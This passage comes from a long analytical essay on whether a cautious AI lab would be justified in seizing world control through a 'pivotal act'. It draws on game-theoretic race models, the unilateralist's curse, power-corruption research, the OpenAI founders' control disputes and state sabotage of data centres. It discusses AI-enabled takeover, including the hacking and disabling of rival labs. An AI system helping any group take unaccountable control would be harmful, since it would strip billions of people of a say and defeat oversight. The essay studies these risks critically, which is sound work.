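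States that opposed the action would face the same review, and either side could be sanctioned if it turned out to be wrong. If the Security Council blocked the action, the state proposing it could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have its own accountability rules.

Only states can use this procedure, but the directors could give their evidence to a government that would use it. They might fear that publicity would warn the founder. If his company were American or Chinese, his government could veto action in the Security Council. The coalition of democracies might get around a Chinese veto, but an American veto would probably divide the coalition. The whole process could easily take more than six months.

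The review afterwards is a bigger obstacle. If the directors only disabled the founder's computers, a court could still fine or imprison them if their evidence proved false. Nobody could enforce a verdict against someone with decisive power, so a lone actor can't seize such power and also satisfy Buchanan and Keohane's conditions. If other states authorised the action and kept enough strength to punish its abuse, the directors would be acting for a coalition rather than alone.

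One objection is that these institutions don't exist, so requiring them effectively bans preventive force while the danger is real. This is a fair argument for a limited strike in a desperate case. The directors could still imitate the procedure by showing their evidence to people who would not profit from the strike and by standing trial afterwards, but neither step would make a seizure of power accountable.

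### Would permission become a duty?

Suppose the limited strike is permissible. Luban warns that in matters of life and death, what a state may do is almost the same as what prudence requires it to do. McMahan thinks that some preventive wars might even be morally required. Both are writing about governments, which have a special duty to protect their citizens. The directors have only the ordinary duty everyone has to prevent great harm, which probably requires them to warn governments and hand over what they know. But ordinary duties of rescue rarely require people to harm innocent bystanders, and a seizure would harm billions of them.

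Consequentialists would reject that distinction, but their version of the duty depends on very uncertain estimates. In the earlier worked example, a modest change in the actor's chance of keeping the future open reversed the ranking of seizure and restraint. If those were the only options, a consequentialist would have to call seizure obligatory under one guess and forbidden under the other.

A cautious actor has particular reason to hesitate before seizing power, because it doubts its own moral views. To believe that it must seize power, it would have to be confident that good results outweigh the rights of everyone it would rule, and whether they do is one of the most disputed questions in ethics. If it is unsure, it has a reason to prefer measures that most moral views allow, even if their expected results are somewhat worse.

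## Do cautious actors who seize power become what they feared?

If the cautious company took decisive power, it would rule billions of people who had never agreed to it, and nobody could remove it. From the outside, that would look much like a victory for the founder it feared. Critics of protective preemption conclude that the plan defeats itself. Some mean that the directors must already think like the founder to go through with it, while others mean that the directors would start out honest and change once in charge.

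### Sure of what?

The founder is sure about final values, such as what makes a life go well and who ought to govern. The directors don't need that confidence to seize power. A lifeguard can be unsure what makes life worth living and still be confident about a threat, a method and her own trustworthiness: she is sure that a swimmer is drowning, that she can reach him, and that she won't hold him under the water.

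The earlier test for seizure mostly requires the lifeguard's kind of confidence. It depends mainly on the chance that restraint ends in hostile lock-in (w), the chance that a seizure succeeds (s) and the chance that the actor then keeps the future open (h). Someone with deep moral doubts could consistently assign high probabilities to all three, so the directors would not become value-confident simply by seizing power.

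They would need high figures, though. In the earlier example, with w at 0.6, h had to exceed about 0.46. With w at 0.4 and the other figures unchanged, h has to exceed about 0.82, and at 0.3 even a perfectly trustworthy actor only breaks even. So directors who put the danger at 0.6 when it is really 0.4 will accept little more than half the trustworthiness they need. They would also be frightened while judging both the danger and their own trustworthiness.

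Reasons to doubt one's values tend to be reasons to doubt one's other estimates too. The directors doubt their values because confident people in the past were often wrong and couldn't tell, since upbringing and self-interest made their mistaken beliefs seem obviously true. That is an equally good reason to doubt that they would hand power back. Honesty wouldn't be enough either, because they would have to decide when to hand it back and to whom, which is a moral judgement of the kind they wanted to leave open.

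An actor can therefore doubt its own values and still seize power without contradicting itself, but justifying the seizure is much harder. Outsiders could check its estimate of the threat, and engineers could test parts of the method, but nobody can find out how a person will behave with unchecked power until that person has it.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Even directors who made all these estimates carefully would face another problem if other laboratories could also act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning actors, any of whom can do something that affects everyone. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the act would do good. If the act is harmful, one member's overestimate is enough to make it happen, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole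 group. This *unilateralist's curse* resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

If each of N independent actors has a probability p of wrongly judging the act to be good, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10%, the chance is 41% for five laboratories, as in the earlier example, and 65% for ten. No actor in the model is selfish, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

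Laboratories that read the same intelligence reports and hire from the same few universities will make some of the same mistakes, so their errors won't be fully independent. If their errors overlapped completely, five laboratories would be no more likely than one to seize power wrongly, and the figure would stay at 10%. The true figure is probably between 10% and the figure for independent errors. Overlapping errors also make agreement between laboratories weaker evidence that they are right.

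A seizure of power is also worse than the case Bostrom and colleagues model, because they assume that the value of an act doesn't depend on who carries it out. The value of a seizure obviously does, and each laboratory is likely to trust itself more than the others. Five laboratories could agree exactly about the danger and still each conclude that it should be the one to take over.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, though secrecy may prevent that and they may still disagree afterwards. They can also lower their own estimate of an act's value by supposing that everyone else has considered it and declined. In one version of the model, where acts are as likely to be good as bad, each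 of two actors should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

If neither approach is practical, actors can keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They might obey existing laws and institutions, or hold a majority vote among those able to act. If they cannot communicate, each can act only if it expects a majority would approve. In the example, voting would reduce the chance of a mistaken seizure to less than 1%, even if each of the five laboratories still had a 10% chance of error.

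But it is not obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the project was a bad idea and therefore never developed the ability. They also suggest that everyone affected may deserve a say, and a seizure of world power would affect everyone.

A defender of seizure can object that conformity fails in the emergencies that matter most. Suppose a seizure is justified, but each of the five laboratories has only a 40% chance of recognising this. If each acts on its own judgement, there is a 92% chance that at least one will act, but only a 32% chance that a majority would approve. If responsible people are already too timid, the unilateralist's curse might bring them closer to acting as often as they should.

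History gives this objection some support. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action by citing its record, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that conformity would have done better. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. But Ellsberg's critics could still argue with him, and the government could prosecute him. Successful dissenters like him are poor evidence about an act that would leave nobody able to resist.

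The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a closer comparison. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project, according to Bostrom and colleagues. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. His fear in 1939 was reasonable, but he had helped create the weapon to stop someone else from having it first.

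The curse also works in reverse when any single actor can block something. If a treaty needs every signature, the government most pessimistic about it decides whether it passes, so good agreements will fail too often. Cautious actors who prefer forming a coalition to seizing power therefore have a reason not to give every member a veto.

### Sincere reasons for taking power

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors are equally likely in either direction. Yudkowsky, who later wrote about pivotal acts, thinks that people err more often toward seizing power. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, an October 2008 blog post, he suggests that people evolved to see themselves as morally better than a corrupt ruling group, to overthrow it for the good of the tribe, and then to enjoy the benefits of power themselves. In his account, people don't plan this. They inherit both the sincere outrage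 and the later change of heart because ancestors who behaved this way had more children.

If that is right, the directors' strong feeling that they ought to take over is weak evidence that they should. Suppose seizing power is justified on only 5% of the occasions when people consider it, and that people feel sure they are right on 90% of the justified occasions and 30% of the others. Someone who feels sure will then be right only about 14% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how a sincere feeling can be a poor guide if people also often have it when seizing power isn't justified.

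Yudkowsky proposes a flat rule that, for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power "even for the good of the tribe". He avoids forbidding it only when it *seems* to benefit the tribe, because people would reply that in their own case it really does. He still judges rules by their consequences, and claims that people with unreliable judgement get better results by refusing to consider certain acts than by weighing each one.

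The post also considers philosophers' thought experiments in which killing one person is certain to save five. A human could answer that no human mind can be that certain. Yudkowsky regards this answer as a bit of a dodge, since life sometimes forces terrible choices. But unlike the person in the thought experiment, the directors have no guarantee that their seizure of power would work or that they would behave well afterwards.

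The evolutionary story is plausible, but the post gives no data for it. The rule also raises the worry behind the selection argument, that if only decent people follow it, the others will take power. Yudkowsky can reply that the rule forbids cheating to seize power, so the directors could still compete, defend themselves and help others resist.

He exempted well-designed AI from the rule because he thought the tendency to be corrupted by power was a specific human adaptation that would not appear in a machine by itself. That may have been a fair assumption about a mind engineered from scratch, but it is less reassuring for systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing. Either way, the exemption wouldn't cover the directors, who would be humans giving orders to a machine.

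### What experiments show about power

The Stanford prison experiment, the most famous experiment on power, is close to useless as evidence. In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. He stopped after six days because the guards had become abusive. Thibault Le Texier studied the archives for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) and found that the organisers had coached the guards in how to treat the prisoners.

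Many later researchers asked people to remember having power. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) had 57 participants write about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Each participant then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Of those who had recalled being powerful, 33% drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the others. Galinsky's team interpreted this as evidence that power makes people neglect other points of view, but only about a dozen people in total drew the letter that way. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated a different experiment from the same paper with roughly 3,000 people and found no reliable effect.

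That result also casts some doubt on *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012), by Nathanael Fast and colleagues, which would otherwise be very relevant to the directors. In five experiments, people who felt powerful were too sure of their judgement and lost money as a result. Three of the experiments used the same recall task. Another assigned people to roles with more or less power. In that experiment, the overconfidence disappeared when the powerful were made to feel incompetent at their task.

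Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) avoided the problem by giving people actual power over money. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could take more for themselves by choosing options that reduced the group's total earnings. Among 478 participants, leaders abused their position more when they had more followers or more options to choose from. A second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over several rounds. More honest leaders took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of having power. Students playing for modest sums are very different from people running a world government, and a large independent repeat would make the finding more convincing. Still, it is the best experimental reason for directors not to rely on their own good character.

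Other experiments suggest that power brings out traits people already have. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, told 102 undergraduates that they could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Students who first wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who wrote about having power, students who saw being moral as central to their identity took about 5.5, while those who saw it as less central took about 7.5. This study also used the recall task, so the same doubts apply.

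Leaders' behavior also seems to depend on how secure their position is. In *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (2010), Jon Maner and Nicole Mead found that leaders mostly served their groups. But leaders who liked to dominate others withheld useful information and excluded a highly skilled member when they might lose their position. This could mean that perfectly secure rulers would behave better, or equally that the directors should worry about which of them wants the job most.

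### The founders of OpenAI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as an attempt by worried people to reach advanced AI before someone they trusted less did. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, made most of the selection argument in an email to Elon Musk. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

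By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that they needed a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars. Musk, the largest donor, wanted to be its chief executive and majority shareholder. In an email published by OpenAI (2024), he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

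A week later, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They said they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship, and that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AI, but they worried that he would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary".

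They questioned Altman too, asking why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether advanced AI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from raising the question of control, and that they had barely considered what success would mean because doing so seemed arrogant. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He left the board in 2018 and founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023.

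Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Altman testified that Musk had said he wanted control only at the beginning but would not commit to that in a contract, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman said that when the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Daily Journal's *OpenAI co-founder testifies Musk demanded control, walked away when denied* (2026) reported that Brockman told jurors Musk had rejected proposals to limit his authority.

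Musk gave a different account. He confirmed that he had initially sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, but said that later investment would have diluted his share, PBS reported. His lawyers attacked Altman's honesty. Former board members testified that they had removed Altman as chief executive in 2023 partly for resisting the board's oversight. He returned within five days, after employees protested. The jury did not decide who was right about OpenAI's mission, because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026).

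The 2017 emails are good evidence of what the founders feared at the time, even though the witnesses had a lot to gain from their versions of events and OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting the lawsuit. The founders had all worried about one person controlling advanced AI, but sharing that worry didn't make them trust each other with that control. They could distrust each other without anyone lying. Musk may have fully intended to let his share shrink, and Sutskever and Brockman recognized that he might, but they were afraid he would change his mind.

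The episode is also encouraging, because the other founders noticed the problem and refused. They could refuse because Musk still needed them. He had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered that this would stop being true once the company was on course to build advanced AI, because the company would then matter far more than any individual. The directors of the cautious company would likewise lose this check on their power as their AI took over more of the work.

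### Would completely secure power be different?

Not everyone agrees that power corrupts. In a 2026 debate on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI, one participant argued that secure power would make most people better. The debate was about what would happen if one person or a small group controlled a superintelligent AI that obeyed them.

The optimist argued that past rulers behaved badly largely because of their circumstances. They feared rivals who might torture and kill them, their advisers lied to them, and they needed other people's land and labour. Famines caused by bad information and bad management killed far more people than deliberate cruelty did. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have nobody to fear, would get honest advice on request, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. On this view, most people in that position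 would become kinder and more reasonable over decades or centuries. The optimist put the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%.

The optimist acknowledged how uncertain these figures were, and preferred that nobody build such an AI until people understood the risks better. The case for concentrated power was mainly that the alternative could be worse. If very large numbers of people had AI systems able to invent new weapons, the most vicious people might strike first and win.

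The opponent in the debate, who posts as cousin_it, thought that subjects had generally fared worse the more absolute their ruler's power was. The main example was King Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians while presiding over atrocities in the Congo. The same man ruled both, so his character can't explain the difference. He was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, while the Congo was effectively his private property until 1908. The optimist answered that Leopold wanted money from rubber, which a ruler with superintelligent AI would not need. cousin_it replied that a ruler who needs nothing from people may push them aside, as the early United States did to Native Americans. Honest advice would not be much protection either, because rulers like to be agreed with and would choose an AI that agreed with them.

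Neither side has evidence from a situation close to the one they were debating. The sceptic cites real rulers, but none of them was safe from overthrow, and the optimist is right that this may have made many of them worse. The optimist cites psychology research, which the optimist admits supports that idea only indirectly. Maner and Mead's finding about insecure leaders fits it fairly well, but the leaders in Bendahan's study took more as their power grew, even though their followers could not threaten them. The estimate of 1–10% is one person's judgement and isn't based on a record of past cases.

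The estimate also measures the wrong thing for a cautious actor, because the optimist counts a world permanently committed to traditional values as fairly good if everyone in it is happy. In the test for seizure, that world would be a closed but benign order, worth b, so the directors could have a 99% chance of ruling kindly and still have a very low h. The optimist expects rulers to keep changing their minds, because binding themselves would limit their own freedom. But that keeps the future open only for the rulers, and everyone else has to hope they decide well.

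The directors would also start out under threat. They would come to power at the end of a race, with enemies who might still recover, and the optimist agrees that this kind of competition makes people worse. They would have to decide whether to give up any of their power in those first years, when they would have the strongest excuse for keeping all of it.

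## Does planning to seize control provoke the race it is meant to end?

The arithmetic so far assumes that the rival founder moves toward his ideal society at the same speed whether the cautious directors hold back or prepare to take over. A real founder would be watching them. If he learned of their preparations, he might cut his own safety testing, ask an army for protection or strike first. The plan would then have increased the danger it was meant to prevent.

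### What a rival can see

Political scientists call a version of this problem the *security dilemma*. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. But before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do that could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, so Germany had reason to worry even if Britain meant it no harm.

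Rivals can't observe a peaceful intention the way they can count ships, and even a sincere one may not last, since leaders change their minds and cannot bind their successors. The founder can see the directors' data centres, and may learn that their system can break into his, but he can't see that they mean to hand power back. Their promise to do so gives him little reassurance, because a company that meant to keep power would promise the same.

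Leaders often fail to grasp how others see them. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, assured the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical warning that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Jervis points out that people who reason like this will treat a rival's alarm as proof of guilt. If the founder heard of the directors' plan and moved his servers into a bunker, the directors would probably count that against him.

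The founder might not be reassured even if he believed the directors. In 1799 the French government wanted only to protect its territory and the earlier gains of the Revolution, but it had concluded that it could do so only by attacking. Its defensive motive made no difference to its neighbours. The directors' plan would reassure the founder even less, because its purpose is to leave him unable to resist.

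He can also make the selection argument himself. The directors are six months ahead, they have convinced themselves that they are trustworthy, and he doubts that anybody with absolute power would give it back. He can conclude that their rule will probably become permanent if he holds back, so he should take control first. A third laboratory that distrusts both can reason the same way.

This changes the earlier test, in which seizure was worth 0.42 and restraint 0.40. Suppose the founder notices the preparations, and his countermeasures cut the chance of success from 70% to 60%. Seizure is now worth 0.36, less than the 0.40 the directors would have had by never starting. But suppose he also races harder in response, so that if they stop now, the chance of lock-in is 70% instead of 60%. Stopping is then worth only 0.30, so the directors do better to carry on, and they can cite the founder's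 behaviour as evidence that they were right all along.

According to Jervis, the dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often identical in function, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. A company that wanted only to protect itself could at least try to look harmless by guarding against theft and letting outsiders examine its systems, but one that wants a decisive advantage can't do this honestly, because it needs the ability to attack.

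### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of the trade-off between safety and speed. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everybody.

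A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if another team does, where e is the hostility between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, and it values this more if it is hostile to the others. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with n equal teams is one case in n. The two effects balance when

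safety = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Extra teams and extra hostility therefore both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because cutting corners gains little in a race that skill mostly decides.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everybody's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

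| Teams | Hostility (e) | No team knows any skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own skill or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader who can see a close competitor will drop precautions to stay in front. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. With μ at 6 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

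The important number for a cautious actor is e, which measures hostility between teams. Losing to a company that will shut you down and govern you is much closer to a disaster than losing to one that will sell its AI and leave you in business, so a plan to take control would make every other team more hostile as soon as it leaked. In the two-team rows, doubling hostility raises the risk from 0% to 50% if no team knows any team's skill, and from 42% to 67% if every team knows every team's skill.

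The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model leaves out sabotage and agreements to slow down, and the first success decides the outcome. Teams would take less risk if second place were worth having. But lower hostility between teams reduces the risk in every version of the model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing hostility by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. RAND reached a compatible result with another simplified race model, in which teams have reason to accelerate until someone designs a way to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

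The result about information counts against the hope that openness will calm a race. But Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, argues that the worst danger lies in a long period when states can't tell how close their rivals are, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. She is concerned with wars that begin with a miscalculation, while Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with accidents caused by haste. Openness could easily make such wars less likely and accidents more likely.

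### Inside the laboratory

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks a laboratory would do damage merely by intending a pivotal act, long before it could carry one out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he considers a laboratory that plans to use its AI to shut down all the others by force, perhaps through hacking or sabotage that hurts nobody. It would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and they would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders. As it grew, new employees would express doubts, and their colleagues would start to wonder who might betray the plan. If the laboratory did get a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

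News of the plan would also spread, since employees change jobs. Other laboratories would fear for their property, and even for their physical safety if an attack on their hardware went wrong, so they would take more risks to finish first. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the head of a laboratory with such a plan should be nervous too, because people willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day steal a copy of the AI and use it against their employer.

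Critch offers no data for these predictions. He was relieved that none of the successful laboratories seemed to hold this philosophy. OpenAI is a partial test because its founders fell out over control, although they didn't plan to shut anyone down. By 2023, people who had left OpenAI had started two more competitors, Anthropic and xAI. That is roughly the pattern Critch would expect, but the money to be made in AI would have attracted new companies anyway.

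Critch objects to AI companies planning to provide the means to destroy a runaway AI's hardware in an emergency, but not to humanity having those means. He argues that long before a company could overpower its competitors, it would probably have systems with surprising abilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

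He calls his alternative a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions each make part of a change that a pivotal act would make all at once. His example is a worldwide network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI by firing an electromagnetic pulse. If one laboratory imposed the network on everybody, that would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, several states and companies might design and build the devices and install them in their own territories. The change would be gradual, and nobody would have reason to think that a single group was about to take over the world.

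One reader replied that people consider pivotal acts precisely because most other organisations aren't worried. Telling them that this is the United Nations' job doesn't help, the reader argued, if they can't make the United Nations care, and "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Yudkowsky objected more sharply, asking who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such acts are, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague.

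Yudkowsky is right that the finished network could be as oppressive as anything a lone laboratory would build. But who builds it still matters, because a dozen governments that each control a part can refuse to let the others misuse it. The first reader's point is harder to answer. Critch concedes that a pivotal process would require solving many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that humanity will manage it. Nobody has shown that either a gradual process or a pivotal act can stop dangerous AI in time, but only the pivotal act gives other laboratories a reason to hurry.

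### Sabotage between states

A state that fears a rival's AI project can attack that project as well as speed up its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that an American project to build superintelligence first and monopolise it would alarm China and prompt it to respond. They expect rivals to answer any state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Such a project is vulnerable to sabotage because it needs enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide or protect.

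If the case for mutual sabotage is right, no state could openly build its way to a decisive advantage, and the premise that a seizure would succeed is probably false. Its proponents contrast it with a pivotal act because several states can each stop the others, and no single state can stop everybody.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, though, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state that relies on sabotage has to act first, based on a guess about how close a rival is to building superintelligence.

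*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees some value in mutual threats to attack AI projects, especially if there were good evidence that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Such threats would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But the threats would probably delay advanced AI without stopping it for good, and they could lead to war. The paper also warns that if companies learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing the threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

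Game theory gives a little more reason to hope for cooperation than the threats do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game. If they play only once, they sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. When the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation to limit the spread of the technology can become possible.

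The most direct study of whether an AI race could start a war is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival from getting one. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about attacks on the state that is pulling ahead. Burdette and Demelash's finding gives a cautious actor a different reason to worry, because the most likely attacker is a state with the monopoly that the actor hopes to gain.

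Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised a later version of the study in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). The risk of an attack depends on how large a shift in power leaders expect, how well one would work, what losses it would bring, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest if they believe that the technology will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect whoever gets it first to stay ahead. Clark saw a problem for people who advise governments, since leaders who fully understand how powerful AI might become are more likely to attack. The selection argument is very well suited to producing the beliefs that make war likely, because it implies that the winner may control the future permanently.

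Those beliefs may be false. Fearon, who developed the standard model of preventive war, doubts that AI would let anyone dominate a country with nuclear weapons. In the RAND collection, he argues that no AI could guarantee that a first strike would destroy a well-prepared nuclear force, or that a defence would stop all of its weapons. The attacker could never rehearse the operation in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. Even a state with a much stronger economy and army couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed country. He concludes that the fear of China winning the AI race is a weaker reason for extreme measures than many people think.

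Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another of the papers, thinks leaders' beliefs will matter more than the facts. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may attack. If both Fearon and Mueller are right, an attempt at decisive control could be too weak to succeed but frightening enough to start a war.

Mueller also explains why small-scale sabotage is hard to deter. Some attacks on AI projects would take so few resources that even a slim chance of success would make them worth trying, and the victim might never learn who was responsible. The usual remedy is to spread data centres out and add spare capacity so that no single attack does much damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on this kind of resilience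 instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Such measures threaten rivals less than a bid for dominance does, but they could also bring about the situation that *Against racing to AGI* warns of, in which only missiles would work against an AI project.

### How it looks from Beijing

The selection argument requires a rival who is trying to win, and American writers usually name China. But according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, artificial general intelligence is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but isn't the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first, copy the results and put them to better use. A government following that strategy would want spies in American laboratories and would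 have little reason to attack those laboratories.

An American bid for permanent control would remove China's option of following the leader, since China can't follow a leader who has the power to stop it. The plan might then turn China from a fairly relaxed competitor into the determined one the planners had assumed it was.

Chinese planners already have some grounds for suspicion. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. If China made a surprise breakthrough, CNAS says the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, perhaps before the system was finished, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS presents these as precautions, and it also wants AI on the agenda of talks with Beijing. But a Chinese reader can recognise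 the selection argument in them, applied to the United States and China. Attacks on data centres have also already happened, as Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during a wider war.

American proposals to slow down meet the same suspicion if they assume that the United States stays ahead. Amodei, who now favours a slower pace, has also argued that democracies should keep their lead. Under such a proposal, China would be agreeing to stay behind in return for promises that a stronger America could later break, which is the commitment problem again. An overwhelming American lead might make Beijing more willing to sign an agreement, as Anthropic hopes, or to resort to sabotage while it still could.

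China's actions so far fit neither prediction closely. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, and CNAS thinks the prospects for diplomacy have improved since. So China was willing to talk while it was behind, but that doesn't mean it would accept a permanent American lead. Neither government was openly trying to take decisive control at the time.

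### When rivals cannot react

A plan to seize control can only provoke people who would otherwise have held back. If the founder is already racing as hard as he can, the directors lose little by alarming him. Jervis warned against too much reassurance as well as too little. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War. Their policy helped to destroy Europe, although it was well designed to avoid a needless conflict with a satisfied Germany.

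The objection that seizure provokes a race also assumes that rivals have time to respond. If progress were abrupt enough, a lead of a few months might become overwhelming before any government had finished discussing it. The objection would then fail, but the directors' other problems would remain, such as whether they would keep the future open.

Secrecy might achieve the same thing more slowly. A company can't easily hide a huge data centre, but it could perhaps hide what it runs there. But rivals know this too, so if a secret seizure is possible, every large laboratory becomes a suspect, and an honest one can't prove that it isn't planning anything. Armstrong and colleagues, whose model mostly favours ignorance, note that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

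Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking the directors' estimates. The directors couldn't show their evidence to other laboratories, as the remedy for the unilateralist's curse requires, or to a government that might tell them they were wrong about the founder. The Manhattan Project suggests that secrecy could keep elected officials uninformed for longer than rivals. Most of Congress knew nothing about the atomic bomb, and Harry Truman got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was already passing the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union.

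## Do people who seize power to protect a free order give it back?

The earlier test for seizing power depends heavily on h, the chance that the cautious directors would keep the future open once in charge. The nearest thing to evidence about h is the record of people, most of them soldiers, who took power by force while promising to rescue a free system and then step down.

### Coups that promise elections

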